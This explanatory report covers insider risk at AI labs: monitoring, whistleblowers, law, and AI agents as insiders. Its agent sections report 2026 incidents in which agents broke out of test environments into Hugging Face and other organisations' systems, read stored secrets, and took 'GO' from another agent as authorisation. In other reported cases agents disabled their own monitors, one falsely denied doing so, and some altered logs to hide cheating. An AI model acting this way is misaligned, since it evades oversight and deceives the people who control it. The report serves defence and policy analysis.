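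*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes a field experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked some of the students' work for mistakes. The checks improved the work only when the penalties were harsh, and they made students less punctual whatever the penalty. About 10 percent of the students stole, and the checks did not change that rate. The researchers were monitoring mistakes, not theft, so the result suggests that one kind of monitoring may not deter another kind of offence. For example, visibly logging access to weights may do nothing to discourage someone at a lab from photographing a design document.

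Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction*, combined results from 70 groups of people:

| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Performance | −0.01 |

Counterproductive behaviour includes loafing, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating colleagues. The correlation of 0.09 means monitored staff did slightly more of it. Ten of the 11 groups behind that figure were studied outside the laboratory, so misconduct may have caused some of the monitoring. Results also varied so widely between studies that the true correlation in a particular workplace could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4. Monitoring therefore probably goes with less misconduct in some workplaces and more in others.

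Monitoring can also move a problem instead of removing it. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* cites a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their daily driving hours but more likely to crash. Edward Snowden knew that the NSA logged ordinary desktop computers, so he asked for a different kind of workstation.

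These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies covered different kinds of monitoring. The hospital and the restaurants watched for one clearly defined offence, and offenders could expect someone to notice. Much of the discouraging research concerns general surveillance of how people work. A lab therefore has better grounds for logging every human read of its weights than for recording its engineers' keystrokes all day, which would probably add little deterrence and annoy them considerably.

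### Fair treatment and support

Carnegie Mellon's CERT Division uses the term "positive deterrence" for reducing people's wish to do harm, as a complement to controls that rely on the fear of being caught. Its three parts are engagement with the job, good relations with colleagues, and a belief that the organisation supports its staff. CERT's researchers consider support the foundation of the other two. Positive deterrence includes explaining why someone missed a promotion, disciplining people consistently and helping staff through a divorce or a debt. The critical-path model lists these setbacks as stressors, and they are easier to deal with before an employee has a grievance.

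In an experiment, Thiel and colleagues varied how respectfully an administrator treated participants and whether they received a promised cash reward. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes research by James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and other economists, who distinguish employees who cheat when they can get away with it from those whose goodwill towards the employer keeps them from cheating. Strict monitoring may restrain the first group but reduce the second group's goodwill.

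Openness about the monitoring itself helps too. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues) found more positive attitudes among staff whose employers monitored them more transparently and less invasively. A lab can publish what it logs and why, but keep its alert thresholds secret.

A fair promotion system won't dissuade someone who took the job to steal. CERT's approach is more likely to work on employees who start out loyal, as the large majority do.

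### Which insiders would a lab deter?

No published experiment has tested whether monitoring deters people with access to frontier model weights. The table below is a judgement based on how closely each kind of insider resembles the people studied.

| Insider | Closest evidence | Likely effect of known monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Curious employee who opens files outside their work | Hospital staff | Strong, especially after a prompt message |
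| Careless employee who leaves a checkpoint in unprotected storage | Hospital staff, in part | Little from a general notice, more from a message after the first mistake |
| Employee who takes files to a new job | Restaurant staff, in part | Moderate, if staff know that the lab reviews transfers when people resign |
| Recruited spy | None | More likely to change the method than the decision |
| Coerced employee | None | Weak against a threat to their family |
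| Someone about to leave the country | None | Weak, because punishment may never reach them |
| Intruder using a stolen account | None | Weak, though a message may alert the account's real owner |

The lower rows differ from the upper ones in the size of the reward. A waiter steals the price of a few drinks. Suppose a buyer offers an engineer $10 million for a checkpoint, and the engineer would pay $20 million to avoid prison. Monitoring deters that engineer only if they put the chance of prison above 50 percent. An engineer who can be abroad within a day, as Twitter's Ali Alzabarah was, may put that chance near zero even if detection is certain. A lab needs controls that block or slow copying by such people.

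An employee who is being blackmailed may fear the blackmailer more than being caught by monitoring. Harsher penalties could even help the blackmailer, because the employee would have more to lose by confessing to the first small leak. Promising leniency and protection to employees who report early that someone has approached them would probably do more good.

Deterring the merely curious still makes spies easier to find. If messages sent soon after access end most idle browsing, fewer innocent reads are left to hide a malicious one. A lab could send a message such as "Your account opened biology transcripts 40 to 52 at 21:14. If this was for work, reply with the job number." The wording matters because nearly everyone who receives such a message will be innocent. If investigators suspect theft of weights, the lab should cut off access before sending any message, because a message would lead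 the thief to hurry.

### How access logs expose whistleblowers

Whistleblowers usually have to read a document before reporting its contents, and access logs record who read it. In 2017 a news site contacted the US government about a classified NSA report it had received. The NSA found that six people had printed the report and only one of them had emailed the news site from a work computer. The FBI arrested that person, a contractor named Reality Winner, before the story appeared, and she was later sentenced to more than five years in prison. Her disclosure was a crime, but the same searches of print and email records would just as quickly identify an employee who had lawfully warned a regulator.

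Monitoring software can't distinguish a whistleblower from a thief by what they read. Frances Haugen copied thousands of pages of internal research before leaving Facebook in 2021 and gave them to US regulators and the press. Much of it was outside her job, so a system that checks whether each access has a work reason would have correctly flagged her.

AI companies search for leakers. Meta said in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for alleged leaking. He said the alleged leak was a document on safety and security preparations that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He also said he had earlier annoyed management by giving the board a memo on weak security. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Outsiders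 can't settle the dispute, because the company holds the records of what he shared and why it investigated him.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security staff had used a special version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of news stories. Staff reportedly gave it a published article, and it searched internal documents and messages for people who had access to the same information. The method would work equally well whether the story was about stolen weights or a concealed safety test.

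Fear of log searches could discourage reporting before any retaliation happens. An employee who has heard that a dangerous test result was left out of a release report needs to open the result to check. An employee who knows that the lab logs and reviews such access may decide not to look, and would then have only a vague rumour on which to base a complaint.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which also requires large AI developers to publish how they secure their weights, has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose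 a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The developer may not punish anyone for making such a report or forbid it by contract. Large developers must also offer a way to report anonymously inside the company. Reports are not anonymous if the company logs who opened the reporting form.

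SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out many of the people whose file access a lab would log. An engineer with no safety duties has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality. Neither law covers giving documents to a journalist. US trade-secret law also grants immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

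The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects more people than California's SB 53. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it protects public disclosure in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. Under the directive, whistleblowers are not liable for how they obtained the information they reported, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. SB 53 has no comparable provision, so a Californian lab could say that it dismissed someone for snooping, not for the report.

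Privacy law also restricts monitoring. EU data protection law requires employers to collect personal data for a stated purpose and not to reuse it for an incompatible one, so they can't automatically use a log kept to protect weights to find a journalist's source. In a 2017 case against Romania, the European Court of Human Rights said courts should consider whether an employer had told staff about monitoring in advance and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. German employers generally need the agreement of the works council, which staff elect, before they introduce a monitoring system. American workers have far fewer safeguards, as Scientific American notes.

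### Limits on searching the logs

A lab can keep a complete log and still restrict its use, most obviously by keeping it from line managers. FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025) summarises a study in which 886 people responded to descriptions of monitoring systems. Respondents found monitoring more invasive of privacy, felt more anxious about being evaluated and were less accepting of it when managers could see the data.

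| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A written list of permitted purposes | Casual searches for people who spoke to a regulator | A manager can call a leak hunt a security inquiry |
| Outside approval for sensitive searches | One executive's private investigation | The company pays the approver |
| Staff codes in place of names | Analysts recognising colleagues | The time and the team may identify the person |
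| A reporting channel run by an outside firm | Identification through visits to the channel | The lab still knows who read the document |
| A tamper-evident record of every search | Secret searches that the company later denies | It reveals abuse only afterwards |

A written list is the easiest of these safeguards to adopt, but the weakest on its own. Outside approval is stronger, and a lab can avoid delaying urgent work by requiring it only for some searches, depending on what prompted them. Investigators trying to find out who copied checkpoint 112 are protecting an asset and should be able to search immediately. Investigators who start from a news story or a regulator's letter and try to find out who supplied the information are looking for a source. They should first have to convince a lawyer who doesn't report to the executives involved that the search is justified. The lab can't ban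 searches for sources entirely, because the published material might include model weights or instructions for a weapon.

The record of searches should go to the board or to a representative elected by staff. If a lab dismisses a whistleblower for an unrelated breach, the record would show whether anyone had searched that person's activity in the days after the whistleblower's report.

Even with these measures, protecting secrets can conflict with protecting people who report wrongdoing. If a lab cuts the number of people who can read a dangerous test result from 300 to 12, both thieves and whistleblowers become easier to identify. The risk to staff is smaller if outside evaluators send their results directly to the board and, where the law allows, to a regulator, because then no employee has to reveal them.

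## What changes when the insider is an AI agent?

Deterrence and fair treatment work on people, but some accounts in a lab's access logs now belong to AI agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, running code, reading files and calling other systems. At the leading labs, agents write most of the code and do a growing share of the research, so they need credentials. An agent repairing a training job may be able to read the checkpoint, edit the code and start more agents.

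Some labs now describe agents as insiders. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety and security goals, refers to "insiders (both human and AI)". In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that its use of agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling and monitoring access, and that its own models might break out of its systems. It has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain model weights.

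### The argument for counting agents as insiders

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, make the case to the US government, which now runs AI models on classified networks. Their argument has four steps:

1. Official definitions of insider risk have two parts: someone has authorised access, and their actions cause harm, whether or not they meant to. Nobody has to settle whether a model can have intentions.
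2. Models now have that access. More than 1.3 million people have used the US military's AI platform, GenAI.mil.
3. Models can do the harm. In tests, they have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work, tried to copy their own weights and lied about what they had done.
4. Most insider programmes define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so an agency could follow every rule and never check its models.

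Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. They recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and deciding in advance which behaviour would end its access.

The third step was the weakest when the memorandum appeared in June 2026, a month before agents at OpenAI did real damage. Much of the evidence came from scenarios that researchers had designed to provoke bad behaviour, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that models might not behave that way in real use.

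### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several released and unreleased models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment, with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to the test. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

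The agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

Nobody had told the agents to do this. Like many human insiders, they started from access they already had. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI had several warnings:

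- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the later security incident did not know how significant the messages were.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the test and the message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the package service. Security staff found a serious break-in and repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
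- On 19 July, another alert came at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

OpenAI therefore had useful records but was slow to understand them and act. Jack Teixeira's unit made a similar mistake by treating each incident as a small breach of the rules.

OpenAI already had software that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It covered most internal coding agents but not these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made the software better at spotting this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened.

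OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. An hour would have been fast enough to protect the secrets on 19 July, but it would be too slow to stop an agent from copying a checkpoint, which could take only minutes.

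### Which controls carry over from people?

Agents can do the same damage as people, but the defences against them differ more than "functionally indistinguishable" suggests. For example, an agent has no debts, former employers or relatives abroad for a background check to examine.

A lab can test a model in the same situation thousands of times, which it cannot do with a job applicant. But the results depend heavily on the model's instructions and the software around it. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack systems during the same security test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that customers get. A lab should therefore approve a specific combination of model, instructions and tools for sensitive work, and test again when any of them changes.

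Fear of punishment also doesn't deter an AI agent, which can't lose a salary or go to prison. The lab can retrain the model, but this may teach it to evade detection rather than stop misbehaving. Anthropic says it modified the monitor it uses during training to avoid rewarding evasion. It also tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, because this might teach the model to hide what it is doing.

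Agents don't resent a manager, but something like a stressor contributed to the OpenAI incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A lab can remove impossible tasks, or reward agents for stopping, much more easily than it can prevent stressors in an employee's life, such as a divorce.

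Second-party approval is a weaker control when both parties are AI agents. Two copies of one model are likely to share the same faults, so a lab should not treat one agent's approval of another as equivalent to a second person's approval. During the OpenAI incident, an agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

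A lab can record an AI agent's activity much more completely than a human insider's. A person can memorise a document or discuss it outside work without leaving a record, but an agent's instructions, answers and commands pass through software that the lab runs, so the lab can keep all of them. It can often keep the agent's written reasoning too. One OpenAI agent wrote that its attack on Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope". Investigators don't usually get this kind of evidence from a human thief. The reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, so they still need to compare it with the commands.

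Agents are unlikely to resent this monitoring, but their records also show what employees asked them to do, so searches of those records need the same limits as searches of staff activity.

The lab also has less time to review its logs. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to gaining administrative control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, warns that an agent may complete an action before monitoring identifies a problem, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action.

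### Tracing an agent's action to a person

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a training job is slow. The agent starts five others, and each of those starts five more, so 31 agents are working on one request. One of them deletes a filter that keeps dangerous material out of the training data. All 31 share the account "research-agents" with the agents of 200 other engineers. The log correctly shows that "research-agents" deleted the filter, but investigators still have to consider 201 people and possibly thousands of agents.

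Both sides of the Hugging Face incident had this difficulty. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared a credential by design, until OpenAI removed it from new jobs in early July. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an AI agent system was responsible, but did not know which model it used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The companies made the connection on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

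A lab can avoid much of this work by giving each agent its own short-lived credential, as it would for a scheduled job, and recording the chain of agents back to a person.

| Question | What to record | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The person who started the first agent | Engineer 2291 |
| Which agent acted? | A number for each agent, and for the agent that started it | Agent 19, started by agent 4, started by agent 1 |
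| Which model was it? | Fingerprint of the weights, with the versions of its standing instructions and tools | Weights 9f3c…, instructions version 12 |
| What was it told? | Every message it received, with the sender | "Remove slow steps", from agent 4 |
| What was it allowed to do? | Its own credential, the approval and the expiry time | Edit the job's code until 19:00 UTC |
| What did it do? | Each command and result, recorded by the system that ran it | Deleted one filter |

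The engineer asked for a diagnosis, agent 4 turned this into an order to remove slow steps, and agent 19 removed a filter that happened to be slow. Investigators who saw only the first and last log entries might suspect the engineer of sabotage, but the messages in between show where the task changed. The engineer is still the right person to contact, but whoever let the agents edit safety filters without approval may be more to blame.

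Recording the sender matters because agents also read documents, web pages and messages from other agents, any of which may contain instructions. The agent that accepted "GO" took an instruction from a source that had no authority to give it.

The model's exact version matters because the lab may need to withdraw it. Two OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and a third was involved in the later activity on OpenAI's own systems. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the main model's family had been shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found another checkpoint from that family still running, with little traffic.

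A version number in a log shows which model a server was supposed to run, but someone may have swapped the weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a prototype, completed in September 2026, that checks whether a model's output came from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all the text its models exchange internally, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. If a lab logged the result of such a check alongside each agent's actions, investigators would have stronger evidence of which model had acted.

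### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

The system that runs an agent's commands has to write the log, because an agent's own account can be false. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases at OpenAI in October 2026. In the first, on the 3rd, an agent making a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Someone who read only the repair request would not have understood why the agent turned them off.

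OpenAI discovered the second case on 6 October. An agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's connection to its monitor in order to match an example it was copying. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI says the behaviour could be a "benign" excess of persistence, but that it has no satisfying explanation. In both October cases, the agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring, so its loss was not simply an oversight.

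A lab can act before it knows an agent's motive. Both agents could change the monitoring as part of ordinary coding work. If software required a named person outside the project to approve any such change, neither agent could have made it alone. Regular test alerts would also reveal a monitor that had stopped sending alerts.

Some agents have also tried to tamper with records directly. In OpenAI's tests, models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs, mainly to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the copies that its graders and monitors read, which supports keeping logs outside the control of the agents they record. OpenAI could count only the attempts it found, though these models were unusually open about them in their written reasoning.

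### Anthropic's unread records

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026, Anthropic checked its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

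The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been available for about three months when Anthropic began reading the transcripts on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environments. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring would have exposed the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, had asked who was responsible for reading those network logs, and complained that Anthropic's reply of 24 August did not answer the question.

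Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts, which can easily miss six runs in 141,006. A random 5 percent sample would have had only a 26 percent chance of including any of the six. Software can scan every transcript, but people may still ignore its warnings. In a separate review of its training tasks, Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

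These agents were not insiders in the usual sense, because the tests ran on separate infrastructure and the agents had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems. Claude was also roughly following its instructions, while mistaken about where it was. But a lab that doesn't read transcripts would be just as slow to notice an agent copying a checkpoint.

### "Eyes on everything"

Anthropic's main plan for this problem is a roadmap goal of moving towards what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It wants to keep comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. The target date is 1 January 2027.

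A central record would make many comparisons in this field much easier. An investigator could follow a request from an engineer's message through a chain of agents to a change in the training data, without asking five teams for their logs. AI could read the whole record, which people could not. But if the reviewing model is a copy of the one under review, it may let the same mistakes pass, so a lab should include misconduct by agents in the cases it plants to test its reviewers. The record would also be a valuable target for thieves and would make whistleblowers much easier to find.

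Anthropic has published no progress report on this goal. Its text and date are the same in the May 2026 and 19 October versions of the roadmap, and none of the twelve updates listed in October mentions it. By contrast, Anthropic reported finishing its goal for automated testing of its safeguards almost three months early. The lack of a report doesn't prove that the work is late, since Anthropic withholds some security details from the public version. Anthropic has also reported related work, such as extending its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its agents and recording more of what happens on its servers.

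Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether Anthropic meets the target, because it commits Anthropic only to "moving toward" a state and doesn't specify what share of systems the records must cover. The goal for testing safeguards was clearer, since Anthropic had to match or beat what outside participants had found. The record-keeping target also concerns internal development, so Anthropic could meet it and still have no central record of tests on a partner's servers, where the three incidents took place.

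## What do AI companies promise, and what does the law require?

Anthropic would not break any rule if it missed its target for central records. Much of what AI companies publish about controlling their own staff is likewise either a statement of intent or the company's own account of the controls it has installed. Outsiders have published very few tests of these controls. American state laws mostly require a company to describe its security and follow that description, while the European Union asks for more.

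### What five developers have published

Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework used RAND's security levels (SLs) to recommend roughly SL2 for a model that could give serious help with chemical or biological weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. RAND's threat model includes insiders only at SL3 and above, so Google could follow its SL2 recommendation without protecting the model from Google's own engineers.

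OpenAI reported in June 2024 that access to stored research weights required approval from more than one person, and that its research network allowed traffic only to listed destinations. Its April 2025 framework for dangerous capabilities added monitoring and regular audits by outside firms to the company's planned security controls. Its agents still reached the internet from a supposedly isolated test in July 2026, so a control that a company reports on one system may be missing or defective on another.

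Meta promised in February 2025 to restrict any model in its highest risk category to a small number of experts, and to protect it from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which lets Meta weigh security against cost. In August 2025, xAI described its security as sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. That arguably includes a disgruntled engineer, though xAI did not say so. The same month, xAI sued Xuechen Li for allegedly copying confidential files.

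*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the features of these policies, but describes them as intentions. To judge whether a company has carried out its intentions, an outsider needs a more specific list of controls, such as the one Anthropic has published.

### Anthropic's ten controls

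Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten "notable" controls on model weights. The last column below is a judgement of how much each control would hinder someone who already has approved access.

| Control | What Anthropic reports | Effect on an approved insider |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Caps on the speed of data leaving sensitive environments | Strong if the cap is low |
| Two-party approval | A second employee approves each request for access | Strong if approvers read the requests |
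| Software allowlist | Staff devices run only approved programs | Some, since it blocks home-made copying tools |
| Hardware security keys | Staff log in with a physical token | Little, since the insider has a token |
| Approved devices | Only company-managed devices can log in to weight systems | Some, since it rules out a personal laptop |
| Cloud storage limits | Technical rules block writing weights outside the company's perimeter | Strong, unless the insider can change the rules |
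| Short sessions | Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Little |
| Network segmentation | Barriers separate systems of different sensitivity | Little for someone already inside the barrier |
| Central monitoring | Software searches combined logs for anomalies | Depends on who follows up the alerts |
| Network source rules | Systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations | Some, since the insider must work from an approved one |

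Several of these controls work better against an intruder with a stolen password than against an employee. Hourly logins, for instance, limit how long an intruder can use someone else's session, but an employee can log in again.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a longer list as a non-binding plan, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to remove standing high-privilege access to weights and to require a justification and an employee's approval for temporary access. It also planned central log storage, research tools that give no direct access to weights, decoy weights, and a programme to encourage staff to report insider risks. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that two-party authorisation and egress limits were in place. The February 2026 list includes central monitoring, but not decoy weights, the insider programme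 or the restricted research tools. Anthropic may have them anyway, since it did not present the February list as complete and has good reason not to disclose its decoys.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary written from a security specialist's point of view, the ten controls had not changed by Anthropic's second risk report in August. But Anthropic had now redacted caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. In February it had marked only one redaction in the list, on two-party approval. A redacted caveat could be a minor technical detail or an exemption for a whole team.

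Anthropic also gave reasons to expect theft to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Its models are improving faster than its defences, and so, as a result, are the attackers who might want them. As it closes off other ways to get an unrestricted model, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

Some of the measures Anthropic reported at the end of August go beyond the list. Besides cutting standing access, Anthropic said it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and extended the recording of activity on its machines. It also said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic describes this work as completed, but it is the only source for these claims.

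### Who counts as a "sophisticated insider"?

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is the stronger of Anthropic's two current sets of protections. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of people those protections had to withstand. The list had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.

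Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Even an engineer with no hacking skill and no plan to steal anything counts if their job gives them that access or lets them request it. The exclusion therefore covers the employees with the best opportunity to steal weights.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the substance and timing of the revision. Anthropic had called it minor, but had not said how many employees could get this access or explained what "systems that process model weights" included. The exclusion is small if the phrase covers only a few storage administrators, but it could take in much of the technical staff if it covers everyone who can run a training job. Greenblatt also objected that a company should not quietly lower a requirement just before it has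 to meet it, since a safety policy is written in advance to bind the company when compliance becomes inconvenient.

Anthropic explains its reasoning in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its main concern at ASL-3 was that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. Relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, so Anthropic judged that they did not significantly affect the risk. Its other concern was that AI systems might sabotage the company from inside, which generally does not require stolen weights.

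The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable when it compares how often jailbreaks and model theft would happen. It is weaker on consequences, because Anthropic can repair its safeguards after a jailbreak but cannot recall a stolen model. The argument also depends on how many employees have access, which is what Greenblatt wanted to know.

Anthropic's policy said ASL-3 should withstand corporate espionage teams. But Anthropic runs its models on computers that belong to other companies, including Google, which develops competing models. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on AI safety, asked how ASL-3 could withstand such teams if a cloud provider's executives could order their staff to take the weights from machines in their own data centres.

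Jason Clinton, from Anthropic's security leadership, replied that this threat was outside the policy's scope and that the May revision made this clear. Habryka disagreed, arguing that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees, not the staff of Amazon or Google. He inferred from Anthropic's replies that it regarded cloud providers' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders. On that reading, hundreds of people outside Anthropic had the opportunity and a motive to take its weights, and the policy did not commit Anthropic to stopping them. Habryka thought Anthropic probably also doubted that a provider could easily carry out such an attack.

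Clinton's use of "insider" is defensible under the usual security definition, which includes contractors and suppliers' staff. But that definition is meant to treat suppliers' staff as a risk to manage, and Anthropic used it to exclude them from a commitment. One idea from the dispute would help with either group. A person can be authorised to run a model but not to copy it to a new machine or work on it without detailed logging. A company could then treat an unlogged copy as a breach, whoever made it.

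The exclusion limits what Anthropic promises but does not remove any controls. Two-party approval, for example, applies mainly to the people the policy excludes.

### What version 3 changed

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. In earlier versions, it committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In version 3, it separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own.

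The second part has the strongest language on insiders. Once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that "even malicious employees" with maximal access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require compartmentalisation, controls or monitoring that restrict everyone up to the chief executive. It also recommends security roughly at SL4. Anthropic's own plans at that threshold are less demanding: ambitious security research, central logs that AI searches for insider threats, and published risk reports.

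Anthropic would delay development as needed to meet a higher standard if it had a significant lead in developing such a model, or strong evidence that all its leading competitors had adequate protections. Outsiders would find either condition hard to verify. For models that could help amateurs make known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but according to the February risk report, these still do not cover sophisticated insiders.

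Version 3 describes the insider problem more fully than version 2 did, but commits Anthropic to less. Committing to less is more candid than making a promise the company expected to break, but an employee or investor who read only the recommendations would overestimate the company's obligations.

### What outsiders have tested

METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research. The review did not cover the ten weight controls, which are in a separate appendix. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal use of AI, according to the August commentary. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

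Anthropic has published results for that monitoring system too. In an early test, an AI supervisor caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks by coding agents, and all 37 simpler ones that the UK's AI Security Institute supplied. The February list of weight controls has no such figures for, for example, how often approvers refuse a suspicious request or how long staff take to notice an unusual transfer.

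Good test results also apply only to activity the system covers. The August commentary describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored afterwards. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because of the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

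Anthropic says independent assessors evaluate its security, and it makes their certificates available to customers (Anthropic, 2026). These certificates usually show that a company has a documented process and follows it. That is useful, but it is a much less demanding test than hiring someone to try to steal a checkpoint.

The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits information that a reader would need to assess the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, can also ask for a review. thezvi noted that it had not done so for the August report. Reviewers would see everything except legally restricted material, so they could read the six hidden caveats.

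Employees can also catch false claims in Anthropic's report, but fewer of them now see the complete version. Since July 2026, the company has had to show it to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. The change protects sensitive details from insiders.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers both theft and tampering by staff. "Unreleased" probably includes the weights of a commercial model that customers can use only through the developer's service.

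The act sets no minimum level of security. A developer could comply while stating openly that it does not defend against engineers with access to its weights. But if its framework promises two-party approval, the developer could break the law by dropping that rule without amending the framework. The act also prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance.

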